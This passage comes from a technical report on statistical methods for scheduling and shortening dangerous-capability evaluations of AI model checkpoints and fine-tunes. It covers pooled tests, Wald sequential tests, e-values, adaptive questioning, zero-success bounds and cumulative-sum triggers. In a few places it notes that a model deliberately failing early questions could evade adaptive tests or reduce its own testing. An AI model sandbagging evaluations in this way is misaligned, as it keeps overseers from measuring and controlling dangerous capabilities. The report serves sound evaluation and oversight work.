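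The argument is weaker when a new model's assessment relies on an older model's results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) describes improvements in software engineering and agentic work over Gemini 3.7 Flash, yet it uses the older model's results to conclude that the new one is unlikely to reach a threshold. Google says its assessments found no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in the relevant areas, but the model card gives no scores for that comparison. If a company repeats this step with each release, small gains can add up. Five releases that each gain 2 points would end 10 points above the last fully assessed model. Each new version should therefore be compared with that model, not just with its predecessor.

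Among fine-tunes, the strongest is harder to identify. Suppose the dangerous skill of ten fine-tunes follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best will be about 4.6 points above the group's average. Tamura and colleagues found that predictions from ancestry alone have a correlation of 0.37 with true skill. If the lab uses such a prediction to pick one fine-tune, its choice will be only about 1.7 points above average. With a correlation of 0.72, it will be about 3.3 points above. The lab should therefore clear the group only if the chosen version is several points below the threshold. Even then, it can miss an outlier whose dangerous skill has little to do with its score on the cheap test, such as a small model trained specifically for hacking.

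**The worst-case fine-tune.** A lab could train a worst-case version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and test it to cover all its fine-tunes, including future ones. This is more likely to cover outliers than testing a typical version, because the lab deliberately tries to create an outlier. But a positive result doesn't show that any existing fine-tune is dangerous, so the lab would then have to test them separately.

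An outlier could go undetected here if it was trained on better data than the worst-case version, or if it combined skills that the lab had trained separately. Zhou and Rodolà give a small example of the second problem. They tested whether adapters that answer questions about another model's internal activity could extract a secret word that the model had been trained to conceal. Two adapters, each trained on a single task, succeeded at most 9.5% of the time, and the best merge of the two reached 12.6%. An adapter trained on both tasks together reached 23.7%. A lab that makes one worst-case version for biology and another for using tools could miss what a single version trained on both can do.

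**Any member counts.** All ten fine-tunes attempt every task, a computer picks the best answer to each, and experts grade only those answers. This saves only the experts' time, since it takes as much computing as ten separate assessments. This method and the next are untested proposals, and no published study appears to have used either to cover a group of fine-tunes.

The combined score can't be lower than the best member's, as long as the computer picks the right answers. A negative result is therefore strong evidence that every member would test negative. A positive result may be a false alarm, because the members may solve different tasks. If each solves 40% of the tasks independently, the group will solve over 99%. If their failures have a correlation of 0.8 and task difficulty varies smoothly, the group will solve about 54%. The method therefore works best for closely related fine-tunes,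 which are likely to fail the same tasks. The lab can check a positive result by counting how many of the accepted answers came from each member. The test could miss an outlier if the computer picks a polished wrong answer over the outlier's correct one, which is a real risk for open-ended biology tasks.

If the lab splits 100 tasks among ten fine-tunes, it runs only as many tasks as one assessment requires, but it learns only the group's average. Suppose nine of the fine-tunes would solve 40% of the tasks and the tenth would solve 70%. The tenth raises the average from 40% to 43%, but the standard error is about 5 points, so the lab could hardly detect the outlier.

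Dorfman considered a similar case, in which a chemist pools ten batches and measures their average impurity. To be sure of catching a bad batch, the chemist has to retest whenever the average exceeds a tenth of the limit. Likewise, an AI lab with a threshold of 60% would have to retest any group of ten fine-tunes that averaged over 6%. Safe fine-tunes that solve 40% of the tasks would trigger a retest every time, so pooling would save no tests.

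Looking at each member's own ten tasks helps a little. If the lab flags any member that solves at least seven, it has a 65% chance of catching the outlier, but also a 40% chance of flagging at least one of the other nine. A narrow skill is even easier to miss. If the outlier can do five tasks that the others can't, it has a 58% chance of being assigned none of them. Dividing the tasks lets a lab track the average of a family of fine-tunes with little testing, but the lab shouldn't use it to clear individual members.

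The example lab could use eight of its ten full assessments on the final checkpoint without refusals, two worst-case fine-tunes (one for biology and one for hacking, both trained to use tools) and the five fine-tunes with the riskiest data. Screening the other 55 fine-tunes would cost $275,000 and produce five or six false alarms, more than the two remaining assessments could cover. The lab could use those two on the flagged versions whose status is least certain, and put the other flagged versions under the stronger safeguards without waiting for proof.

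## When can a test be stopped early?

A lab doesn't always have to finish a test. If a model fails the first 40 of 100 tasks, the other 60 are unlikely to change the verdict, and skipping them saves money and time. But if staff check the results as they come in and stop as soon as the results look convincing, their error rate will be higher than the one they calculate. To avoid this, the lab has to choose a stopping rule in advance that accounts for the repeated checks.

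### Why watching the results causes errors

A test score is an estimate, so it needs an error bar. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the score. That range contains the model's true success rate about 95% of the time if the tester fixes *n* beforehand and calculates the range once. Each additional look at the results raises the chance of a false finding. Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that, with a nominal error rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false finding is about 14% after five evenly spaced looks and 19% after ten.

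Suppose that a safe model solves 20% of a set of tasks and a dangerous one solves 50%. A fixed test of 32 tasks, which clears any model that solves nine or fewer, wrongly clears a dangerous model 1% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 9% of the time. If staff instead check after every task, they might clear the model as soon as a dangerous one would have at most a 1% chance of doing so badly. They would stop after no successes in 7 tasks, one in 11 or two in 14, for example. Over the same 32 tasks, this rule would wrongly clear a dangerous model 3% of the time.

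Repeated checking causes the same problem in language model leaderboards. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their ranking 200 times as the results arrived. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% made at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs. When the ranking was checked only once, at a planned point, the same methods were wrong less than 4% of the time.

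One remedy is to plan a few looks at the results and require stronger evidence at each. The statistician Stuart Pocock introduced such a method for medical trials in 1977, and *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) applies it to language models. With five planned looks and an overall false-positive limit of 5%, the limit at each look is about 1.6%. The method suits tests that produce results in batches, such as an expert exercise with several groups of participants.

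### Wald's test, step by step

Automated tasks produce results one at a time, so testers can use a more efficient method called the *sequential probability ratio test*. Abraham Wald devised it during the Second World War to inspect manufactured goods. After each result, the tester calculates how much better one of two hypotheses explains the data than the other.

1. The lab chooses two success rates to tell apart, here 20% for a safe model and 50% for a dangerous one.
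2. It chooses its error rates, here 1% for misses and 10% for false alarms.
3. It starts a running total at zero. A success is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as likely from a dangerous model, so each one adds ln 2.5 = 0.916. A failure is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times as likely, so each one subtracts 0.470.
4. It flags the model if the total reaches ln(0.99/0.10) = 2.29 and clears it if the total falls to ln(0.01/0.90) = −4.50. Otherwise, it runs another task.

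Three successes in a row are enough to flag a model, since they bring the total to 2.75. Clearing a model takes at least ten failures, plus about two more for each success.

The average length of the test is roughly the total's average end point divided by its average change per task. For a safe model, the average change per task is 0.2 × 0.916 − 0.8 × 0.470 = −0.193. The total ends near −4.50 nine times out of ten and near 2.29 otherwise, so its average end point is −3.82. The test therefore takes about 3.82/0.193, or 20 tasks, on average. For a dangerous model, the total rises by an average of 0.223 per task and ends at 2.22 on average, so the test takes about 10 tasks.

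These figures leave out the small amount by which the total usually overshoots a limit. Counting every possible path gives averages of about 23 and 12 tasks, with 6% false alarms and 0.8% misses, which are lower rates than the lab allowed for. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer results on average for either kind of model.

Testing a safe model takes longer than testing a dangerous one, mainly because the lab tolerates fewer misses than false alarms. The limit for clearing a model depends mostly on the miss rate, and the limit for flagging one depends mostly on the false alarm rate. The table uses Wald's approximation.

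| Misses allowed | False alarms allowed | Safe model | Dangerous model | Fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 tasks | 8 tasks | 15 tasks |
| 1% | 10% | 20 tasks | 10 tasks | 32 tasks |
| 1% | 1% | 23 tasks | 20 tasks | 49 tasks |

Most versions are safe, so a lab will usually run the higher of the two average numbers of tasks. Stopping early saves only the cost of the tasks that aren't run. If a full assessment costs $200,000, of which $50,000 is for computing, running 20 tasks instead of 32 saves at most about $19,000. On a $5,000 screening test that is almost all computing, it saves nearly $1,900 per version, or about $160,000 across the example lab's 86 versions.

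The savings in tasks also depend on the gap between the two rates. If a dangerous model solved only 30% of the tasks, the averages would rise to about 150 tasks for a safe model and 80 for a dangerous one, compared with about 250 for a fixed test. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses Wald's test to check whether an AI agent has got worse after a change, and gives an example with the same size of gap. An agent that still succeeds 90% of the time takes about 52 trials to pass. *AgentAssay* reports that an agent that has slipped to 80% fails after about 34 trials, but Wald's formula gives about 54, so a lab that budgeted for 34 would run short.

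Wald's test has no maximum length. When a model solves about a third of the tasks, the running total doesn't trend clearly toward either stopping threshold, so some runs will be very long. The lab should set a cap, such as 60 tasks, and send any model that reaches it to the next stage of testing, as it would a flagged model.

### Bets that stay valid at every look

Wald's test requires the lab to name a dangerous success rate in advance. A lab that can't do this can use a newer family of methods based on *e-values*. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) defines an e-value as a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true.

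The test works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous. In the example, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1.6 after each failed task and by 0.4 after each solved one. If the model's true solve rate is 50%, the average factor is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, so the game is fair. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of *ever* turning $1 into $100. If the lab clears the model only when the gambler has $100, its miss rate is therefore at most 1%, however often staff check the results and whenever they decide to stop. Ten failures in a row are enough to clear the model, since 1.6<sup>10</sup> is about 110.

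To get an error bar, the lab runs a separate bet against every possible success rate and keeps the rates whose bets have not yet won enough to rule them out. The result is a *confidence sequence*, a range that narrows as results arrive and has, for example, a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every look. The lab can stop when the range is entirely below or entirely above the threshold.

E-values are also easy to combine. The product of two independent e-values is another e-value, and so is the average of any two, even if they are related. Suppose one test produces an e-value of 20 against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, and another produces 8. If the tests are independent, the product is 160, which is enough to clear the model at a 1% miss rate. If they might share a weakness, the lab can use only the average, 14, and has to keep testing. Dangerous capability tests often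 share weaknesses, so the average is usually the safer choice.

A test that can be stopped at any look needs more data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighbouring models on a leaderboard with 12,032 questions and found that a result valid at every look needed about 2.15 times as many questions as a single planned test.

Several recent papers try to recover some of that. *CELEUS* (2026) uses a small model to predict how the large one will do on each question and concentrates on questions where the prediction is probably wrong. It needed 54–62% fewer graded answers than a plain e-value method to estimate a score to within 2.5 points either way. In a simulation, its ranges missed the true score 2.1% of the time, within its 5% limit. *CELEUS* also tested *Cer-Eval* (2025), an earlier method that uses the same results both to group the questions and to calculate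 the range, and found an error rate of 16.1% instead of the nominal 5%.

On the MMLU exam questions, *CELEUS* needed 3,242 graded answers, compared with 8,144 for the plain method. But by the usual formula, a tester who fixed the number in advance and checked the results only once would need at most about 1,540. *CELEUS* also runs the large model on every question first, so it reduces grading but not computing. Less grading could still help a lab that pays biologists to grade answers, but few dangerous capability tests have close to 3,000 questions.

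Khosravi and Huo's method is designed for comparing many models, and in the simulation with 200 looks it produced a false statement in only 1.6% of runs. It can also stop testing each model once the question about that model is answered. Deciding which of 395 public models belonged in the top three took 6.2% of the full set of MMLU runs, because most of the models were far from the top. A lab looking for versions near a threshold could expect a similar pattern, with short tests for most versions and long ones for a few.

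### The UK government's stopping tool

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has published a tool called optstop that stops a test when the uncertainty range around a score is narrow enough or has stopped changing. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tried it on nine combinations of task and model, each with about 200 questions asked ten times. It would have cut 57–97% of the trials while changing scores by 0.6 points out of 100 on average and 2.2 points at most.

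Those savings depend on the planned test being much longer than necessary. The tool's ranges may also be too narrow. In one of Pilditch's simulations, they contained the true value only about 80% of the time, when they should have contained it 94% of the time.

A more basic problem for threshold decisions is that the tool requires the same precision however far the score is from the threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a lab needs to distinguish 48% from 52%, but not 5% from 10%. It would be better to stop testing when the range no longer includes the threshold.

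### Choosing the next question

A lab can also save time by choosing more informative questions. It learns almost nothing about the next model from a question that every model gets right or every model gets wrong. Computerised exams for people address this by following a correct answer with a harder question and a wrong answer with an easier one.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this idea to models in training. They used *item response theory*, which gives each model an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. The discrimination measures how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The chance of a correct answer is

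*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>),

and the information that the question provides about ability is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). This is greatest when *P* is one half. With *a* = 2, a question exactly at the model's level provides 1 unit of information, while one that is two points too easy provides 0.07. About 25 well-chosen questions are therefore as informative as 350 that are too easy.

Hofmann and colleagues estimated the difficulty and discrimination of each question from the results of 102 public models. They then tested six other models on six benchmarks, using 61 to 94 checkpoints of each model. After every answer, their method updated its estimate of the checkpoint's ability and picked the most informative remaining question to ask next.

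Scores from adaptive tests varied much less between checkpoints than scores from random sets of questions. The measured variation was 6.1 with 100 adaptive questions and 10.2 with 500 random ones. The adaptive scores also better predicted how models would rank on a different benchmark of the same skill. On MMLU, ten adaptive questions did better than 500 random ones on both measures. Adaptive tests also included fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 per set compared with 0.75 in a random set of 100.

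The test could also stop once its error was smaller than the typical gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. For one model, this took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through. Using 80 questions throughout would therefore waste most of them on the early checkpoints, while using 20 would give imprecise results later.

This is the best evidence that adaptive tests work on checkpoints, but it comes from ordinary benchmarks and models with at most 65 billion parameters. The method is weakest for models better than all 102 reference models, which is where a frontier lab needs it most. It can't estimate the difficulty of questions that no reference model could answer, so it assigns them all the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model soon reaches those questions, and the method can no longer choose sensibly among them. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regular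 updates with results from newer models.

Reference results are also scarce for dangerous capabilities. *BayesAME* (2026) notes that reliable estimates of this kind take hundreds or thousands of reference models, but few models have taken a lab's private biology tests. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) partly addresses this by training a model to predict a question's difficulty from its text, so that new questions don't first have to be tested on many models. Across 22 datasets and 172 language models, item response theory roughly halved the number of questions needed on average, and the predicted difficulties worked about as well as measured ones. A second model writes new questions of a chosen difficulty. Nobody seems to have checked whether the difficulty predictions hold for tasks that no current model can do.

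An adaptive test could also miss a model with a narrow skill. A model fine-tuned only for hacking might fail the first few general questions, and the test would then move to easier ones without reaching the hacking tasks the model can do. The same would happen with a model that failed the first few questions on purpose. A lab should therefore give every version a fixed set of the hardest questions and adapt only the rest. Because the lab mainly wants to know whether a model is above the threshold, it should also choose questions whose difficulty matches the threshold, even if they are too hard for the model being tested.

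Other methods choose questions without relying on accurate difficulty estimates. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) presents one whose intended users include frontier labs monitoring their checkpoints. It needed as few as one-fifth as many questions as random selection to give equally narrow ranges. The method uses past results only to pick questions, so a poor prediction widens the range but doesn't make it wrong. However, its statistical guarantee holds only if the number of questions is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a test that stops early.

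In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) extended the approach to tests that can be stopped at any time. On some datasets, choosing questions at random worked better than their more sophisticated rules. A lab with a small set of tasks could reasonably start with random order.

### Related tasks count for less

Most of these methods assume that each result is a new piece of evidence. But many tests contain groups of similar tasks, or give the model several attempts at each one. Suppose the tasks in the Wald example come in near-identical pairs, so that a model solves both or neither. Ten failures in a row then provide only five pieces of evidence. A dangerous model would fail all five pairs 3% of the time, so the shortest possible run alone would put the lab over its 1% miss rate.

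If tasks come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* results are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For example, 200 tasks in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 54. Repeated attempts at the same question are worse. If they have a correlation of 0.8, as in Chen's experiment with repeated questions, Pilditch's 2,000 trials (200 questions with ten attempts each) are worth only about 240. Pilditch acknowledges that the tool treats repeated attempts as separate evidence, which makes it stop sooner.

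One solution is to treat each group as a single result. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models read financial charts, bets on the average score for each independent block of questions. The lab should also put the tasks in random order. If it runs the hardest ones first, even a dangerous model may fail the first ten.

Random order doesn't guarantee that a short test covers every kind of task. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed benchmarks to see how soon a partial run would have reached the same verdict on which of two agents was better. A partial run was sufficient if it included every group of tasks, was wrong no more than 5% of the time and left at most a quarter of comparisons undecided. One benchmark needed 15% of its tasks, another 25% and a third 90%. A fourth still left too many comparisons undecided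 at 95%, though 75% was enough under a slightly looser rule about how many tasks each group had to contribute. A lab therefore can't take a safe fraction from someone else's benchmark, but it could replay its own past tests in the same way.

### When one success is enough

The test described so far measures how often a model succeeds. For some dangers, it matters more whether the model can succeed at all, because an attacker can keep trying.

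A model that has failed all *n* independent attempts may still have a true success rate above zero. The largest rate reasonably compatible with the results is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which is approximately 3/*n* (the *rule of three*). The usual error bar fails here because its formula gives a standard error of zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning against treating zero events as zero risk to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

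| Attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The ten failures that clear a model in Wald's test are thus compatible with a success rate of 26%. That is acceptable if a model becomes dangerous at a 50% success rate, but not if it becomes dangerous at 1%. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

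When a single success settles the result, early stopping doesn't reduce the number of attempts for safe models, because they must complete every planned attempt. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the number of consecutive failures needed to support a claim that the success rate is below *ε*, with a 5% risk of error, as ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *ε*). That is 299 failures for a rate of 1% and 598 for 0.5%. If the risk of error is cut to 1%, the miss rate in the Wald example, ruling out a 1% success rate takes 459 failures.

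Telling two low harm rates apart takes even more attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a test in which 520 prompts produce no harmful answer. This result is 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 2,000. A tester who had thought the two rates equally likely would lower their estimated probability of the higher one only from 50% to 43%. To make the result ten times less likely at the higher rate, the tester would need about 4,600 harmless answers.

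Pilditch's tool has a safeguard for very low estimated success rates, which requires the range to be five times narrower before stopping. Pilditch tested this on simulated data with a success rate of about 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%; with it, the tool continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. By default, the safeguard applies only below 1%. A safety team should raise that threshold, because otherwise a model that completes a dangerous task one time in 20 would get no extra trials, even though an attacker with 60 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

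### Cutting agent runs short

The methods above reduce the number of tasks. Evaluators can also shorten individual runs, which can last hours. *EarlyEval* stops an agent partway through a task and predicts the outcome from the agent's actions so far, using reference answers and records of other agents on the same benchmark.

Stopping runs that seem likely to fail can make a dangerous model look safe. A run that looks hopeless after an hour may succeed in the fifth hour, especially if the model is better at recovering from mistakes than the agents whose records trained the predictor. Suppose a dangerous model would solve 50% of the tasks, but early stopping cuts off a fifth of the runs that would have succeeded. The measured rate falls to 40%, and in the Wald example the chance of wrongly clearing the model rises from 1% to about 11%.

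Limits on output length can also lower scores. When Pilditch cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's limit on a set of writing tasks from 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to 500, its score fell by about 27 points out of 100. These were not agent tasks, but the result shows that a setting that saves compute can make the same model look much weaker.

The lab can safely stop a run once the model has completed the dangerous task and the tester has checked the result. If it stops a run for any other reason, it should record the outcome as unknown, not as a failure. It should also finish a random sample of such runs to see how many would have succeeded.

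### Errors across many versions

A 10% false alarm rate is tolerable for one version. If the lab tests 86 safe versions, it should expect between eight and nine false alarms and is almost certain to have at least one. The standard fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 10%, each test could have a false alarm rate of only 0.12%.

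That would be a poor choice here. In the Wald example, it would raise the number of tasks needed to flag a dangerous model from about 10 to about 30. A false alarm usually leads to another test, so a lab can tolerate several and should not delay real findings to avoid them.

The correction is more useful for misses. To limit the chance of wrongly clearing *any* of the 86 versions to 1%, each test can allow a miss rate of only about 0.01%. This makes each miss 86 times less likely but roughly doubles the average length of the test on a safe version, from 20 tasks to about 41. Flagging a dangerous version still takes about 10. The 1% limit accounts for chance errors, even when they affect several versions together, but not for a broken setup that makes every version fail the tasks.

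*Multiple Hypothesis Tests Controlling Generalized Error Rates for Sequential Data* (2014) describes stepwise corrections for many tests that can each stop early, including tests that check results at planned points. Khosravi and Huo's method also controls errors across many models, but it needs the full list of models at the start. An AI lab produces new versions week by week, and some are unplanned. The lab could set aside half of its 1% for the unplanned versions, which would add about three tasks to the average test of a safe version.

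## Can cheap measurements replace most full assessments?

A lab's engineers already track how well a model predicts text throughout training, and they run short benchmarks on most checkpoints to see whether the run is going well. If these routine scores showed when something important had changed, the lab could wait for such a change before running the next full assessment. It would need a rule for telling a real rise from noise, a problem statisticians solved in the 1950s. It would also need the scores to rise when the dangerous skill does, which is a much harder problem.

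### Adding up small rises

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published the *cumulative sum* rule, which factories use to notice when a machine has drifted out of adjustment. It keeps a running total of how far results exceed the expected level. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the score of checkpoint *i*, *μ*<sub>0</sub> the expected score and *σ*<sub>0</sub> the usual standard deviation. In the form given by *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, part of an online statistics textbook, the excess is *y<sub>i</sub>* = (*x<sub>i</sub>* − *μ*<sub>0</sub>)/*σ*<sub>0</sub>, and the total is

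*C<sub>i</sub>* = max(0, *C*<sub>*i*−1</sub> + *y<sub>i</sub>* − *k*).

The total starts at zero, and the lab raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, *h*. The *allowance*, *k*, keeps small random rises from adding up. The reset at zero stops a series of low scores from building up a deficit that would hide a later rise.

The best allowance is half the jump that the lab wants to detect. If scores follow a bell curve, a score of *y* changes the logarithm of the evidence for a jump of size *δ* by *δ*(*y* − *δ*/2), so only scores above *δ*/2 add to the evidence. The rule in effect runs Wald's test and restarts it whenever this logarithm falls to zero. According to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, no chart with the same false alarm rate detects a jump of that size sooner on average.

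Suppose a screening test has an expected score of 40 and a standard deviation of 2 points, and the model's true level rises by 2 points after week 4. The allowance is 0.5 standard deviations and the limit is 4 standard deviations.

| Week | Score | Excess | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 39 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 42 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 43 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
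| 6 | 41 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 44 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 41 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 42 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 40 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 11 | 43 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 43 | 1.5 | 4.5 (alarm) |

No single score here is unusual. The highest is two standard deviations above the expected level, which happens by chance about once in 44 checkpoints. The last zero, in week 4, also suggests when the jump happened, which gives the lab a place to start if it needs to search earlier checkpoints.

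The alarm in this series came at the eighth checkpoint after the jump, which is about average. By an approximation from the statistician David Siegmund, the average number of checkpoints before an alarm is

(*e*<sup>−2Δ*b*</sup> + 2Δ*b* − 1) / (2Δ²),

where Δ is the jump minus the allowance and *b* is the limit plus 1.166. A jump of one standard deviation gives Δ = 0.5 and *b* = 5.166, so the answer is 8.3. For a limit of 5, the formula gives 10.3, close to the 10.38 that SigmaXL, a statistics software company, calculates by a more exact method. With no jump, Δ is −0.5 and false alarms come about once in 340 checkpoints. A rule that looked only at the latest score and had the same false alarm rate would take about 25 checkpoints to notice the same jump.

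An eight-week delay is still long in a 26-week run, and would cost about $40 million at the assumed $5 million for each week a crossing goes undetected. A lower limit shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. With a limit of 1, the delay falls to between two and three checkpoints, but a false alarm comes about once every 11 checkpoints. At that false alarm rate, the rule is no faster than looking at each score separately. An AI lab that follows up alarms with a $200,000 assessment would often want a low limit, because a false alarm costs it much less than a week's delay. The cumulative sum is therefore most useful when the lab watches many scores at once. If the lab checks 20 routine scores every week for 26 weeks, with a 10% false alarm rate per check, it will get about 52 false alarms, while 20 cumulative sums with a limit of 4 would produce one or two.

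Using four times as many questions also helps, because it halves the noise from the choice of questions. If that is most of the noise, the 2-point jump becomes two standard deviations, and the alarm comes after three or four checkpoints. Another option is to start the total at half the limit instead of at zero. SigmaXL calculates that this *head start* cuts the average delay from 10.38 checkpoints to 6.35 for a limit of 5, with only slightly more false alarms. It helps only with a jump at the start of the series, so it is best used when a change is most likely, such as at the beginning of reinforcement learning or after a change of training data.

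A factory machine should stay the same, but a model in training should improve, so the lab has to compare each score with a forecast. If the model in the example gains half a point a week more than forecast, its excess grows by a quarter of a standard deviation each week. Without any noise, the total would pass 4 in week 8. That alarm would show that the model is improving faster than the plan assumed, which is a good reason to hold the next assessment earlier, even though there was no sudden jump. The lab should set the forecast at each full assessment and leave it unchanged until the next one. If it keeps refitting the forecast to the latest checkpoints, it will treat the faster progress as normal and never get an alarm.

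### Paying for fewer measurements

The ordinary rule needs a score from every checkpoint. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) proposes a version that skips measurements when recent results give no sign of a change. Unlike in the ordinary rule, the total can fall below zero. When it does, the lab stops measuring and adds a fixed amount, *μ*, to the total for each skipped checkpoint, then starts measuring again once the total is back at zero.

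If *μ* is 0.5 in the example, the score in week 2 takes the total to −1.0, so the lab skips the tests in weeks 3 and 4 and resumes in week 5. The alarm still comes in week 12. A floor under the total limits how many weeks in a row the lab can skip. With a floor of −1.0, the limit is two weeks.

Before any change, the lab measures roughly *μ*/(*μ* + *D*) of the checkpoints, where *D* measures how different scores are before and after the jump. For bell curves with the same spread, *D* equals *δ*²/2, so the example lab would measure about half. In one set of simulations by Banerjee and Veeravalli, the formula predicted 26% and the actual shares were 16–22%. The method did substantially better than skipping a fixed share of measurements regardless of the results. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection in a Decentralized System* (2014) explains that the method's false alarm rate is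 no worse than the ordinary rule's, because its total never exceeds the ordinary rule's total.

Skipping half of the 26 weekly screens saves the example lab only $65,000 in test fees. For a mid-priced test, such as a set of agent tasks that costs $30,000 per run, the method would save $390,000. However, a lower score leads to a longer pause in testing, so a broken test or a model that deliberately did badly would reduce the testing that model received. This weakness matters more for AI models than for machines. The lab should check that a very low score is genuine before it skips any tests.

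### What does general progress predict?

The score that takes the fewest resources to measure is *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that engineers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A lower loss, also called log-perplexity, is better, and a loss of 0.69 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of one half.

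On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use loss to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

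There is a good case for loss as a general measure. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that public models' average benchmark scores rose almost linearly with their ability to compress text, which is equivalent to predicting it. Loss also does not saturate quickly, whereas Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to do so within one to three years.

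But extrapolating pretraining loss has already failed once. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Extending the first line from February to late November would have given a fall of about 0.017, but the second line fell by 0.12. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The data come from a small set of held-out code, so some of the change in slope may be an artefact.

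A more serious problem for a testing schedule is that loss describes the model before reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't reflect what the model learns later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news site's report on the reply, includes the comparisons between loss and Anthropic's general capability index.

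| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by 0.002, about one month's progress at its earlier rate. The index rose by 22 points, more than 16 months' progress at its earlier rate of 16 points a year. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. A lab that waited for loss to change before testing would have missed these gains.

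Loss is also a poor guide to which skills will appear. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, although they were released more than a year apart. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss. This is the main problem with using any general score as a trigger. Even if the lab could forecast perfectly when loss would reach 0.70, it would not know whether a model at 0.70 could design a pathogen.

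Capability indices, which combine many benchmarks, at least include the effects of reinforcement learning, but they are too noisy to show weekly progress. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 155.1 on its index, with a range from 153.0 to 157.2. If the errors for two models are independent, the gap between their scores is uncertain by about 3 points either way. A lab could reasonably run a new full assessment whenever the score has risen 4 points since the last one. If scores rose 16 points a year, that would mean an assessment every 13 weeks. If they rose 1 point a week, it would mean one about every four weeks.

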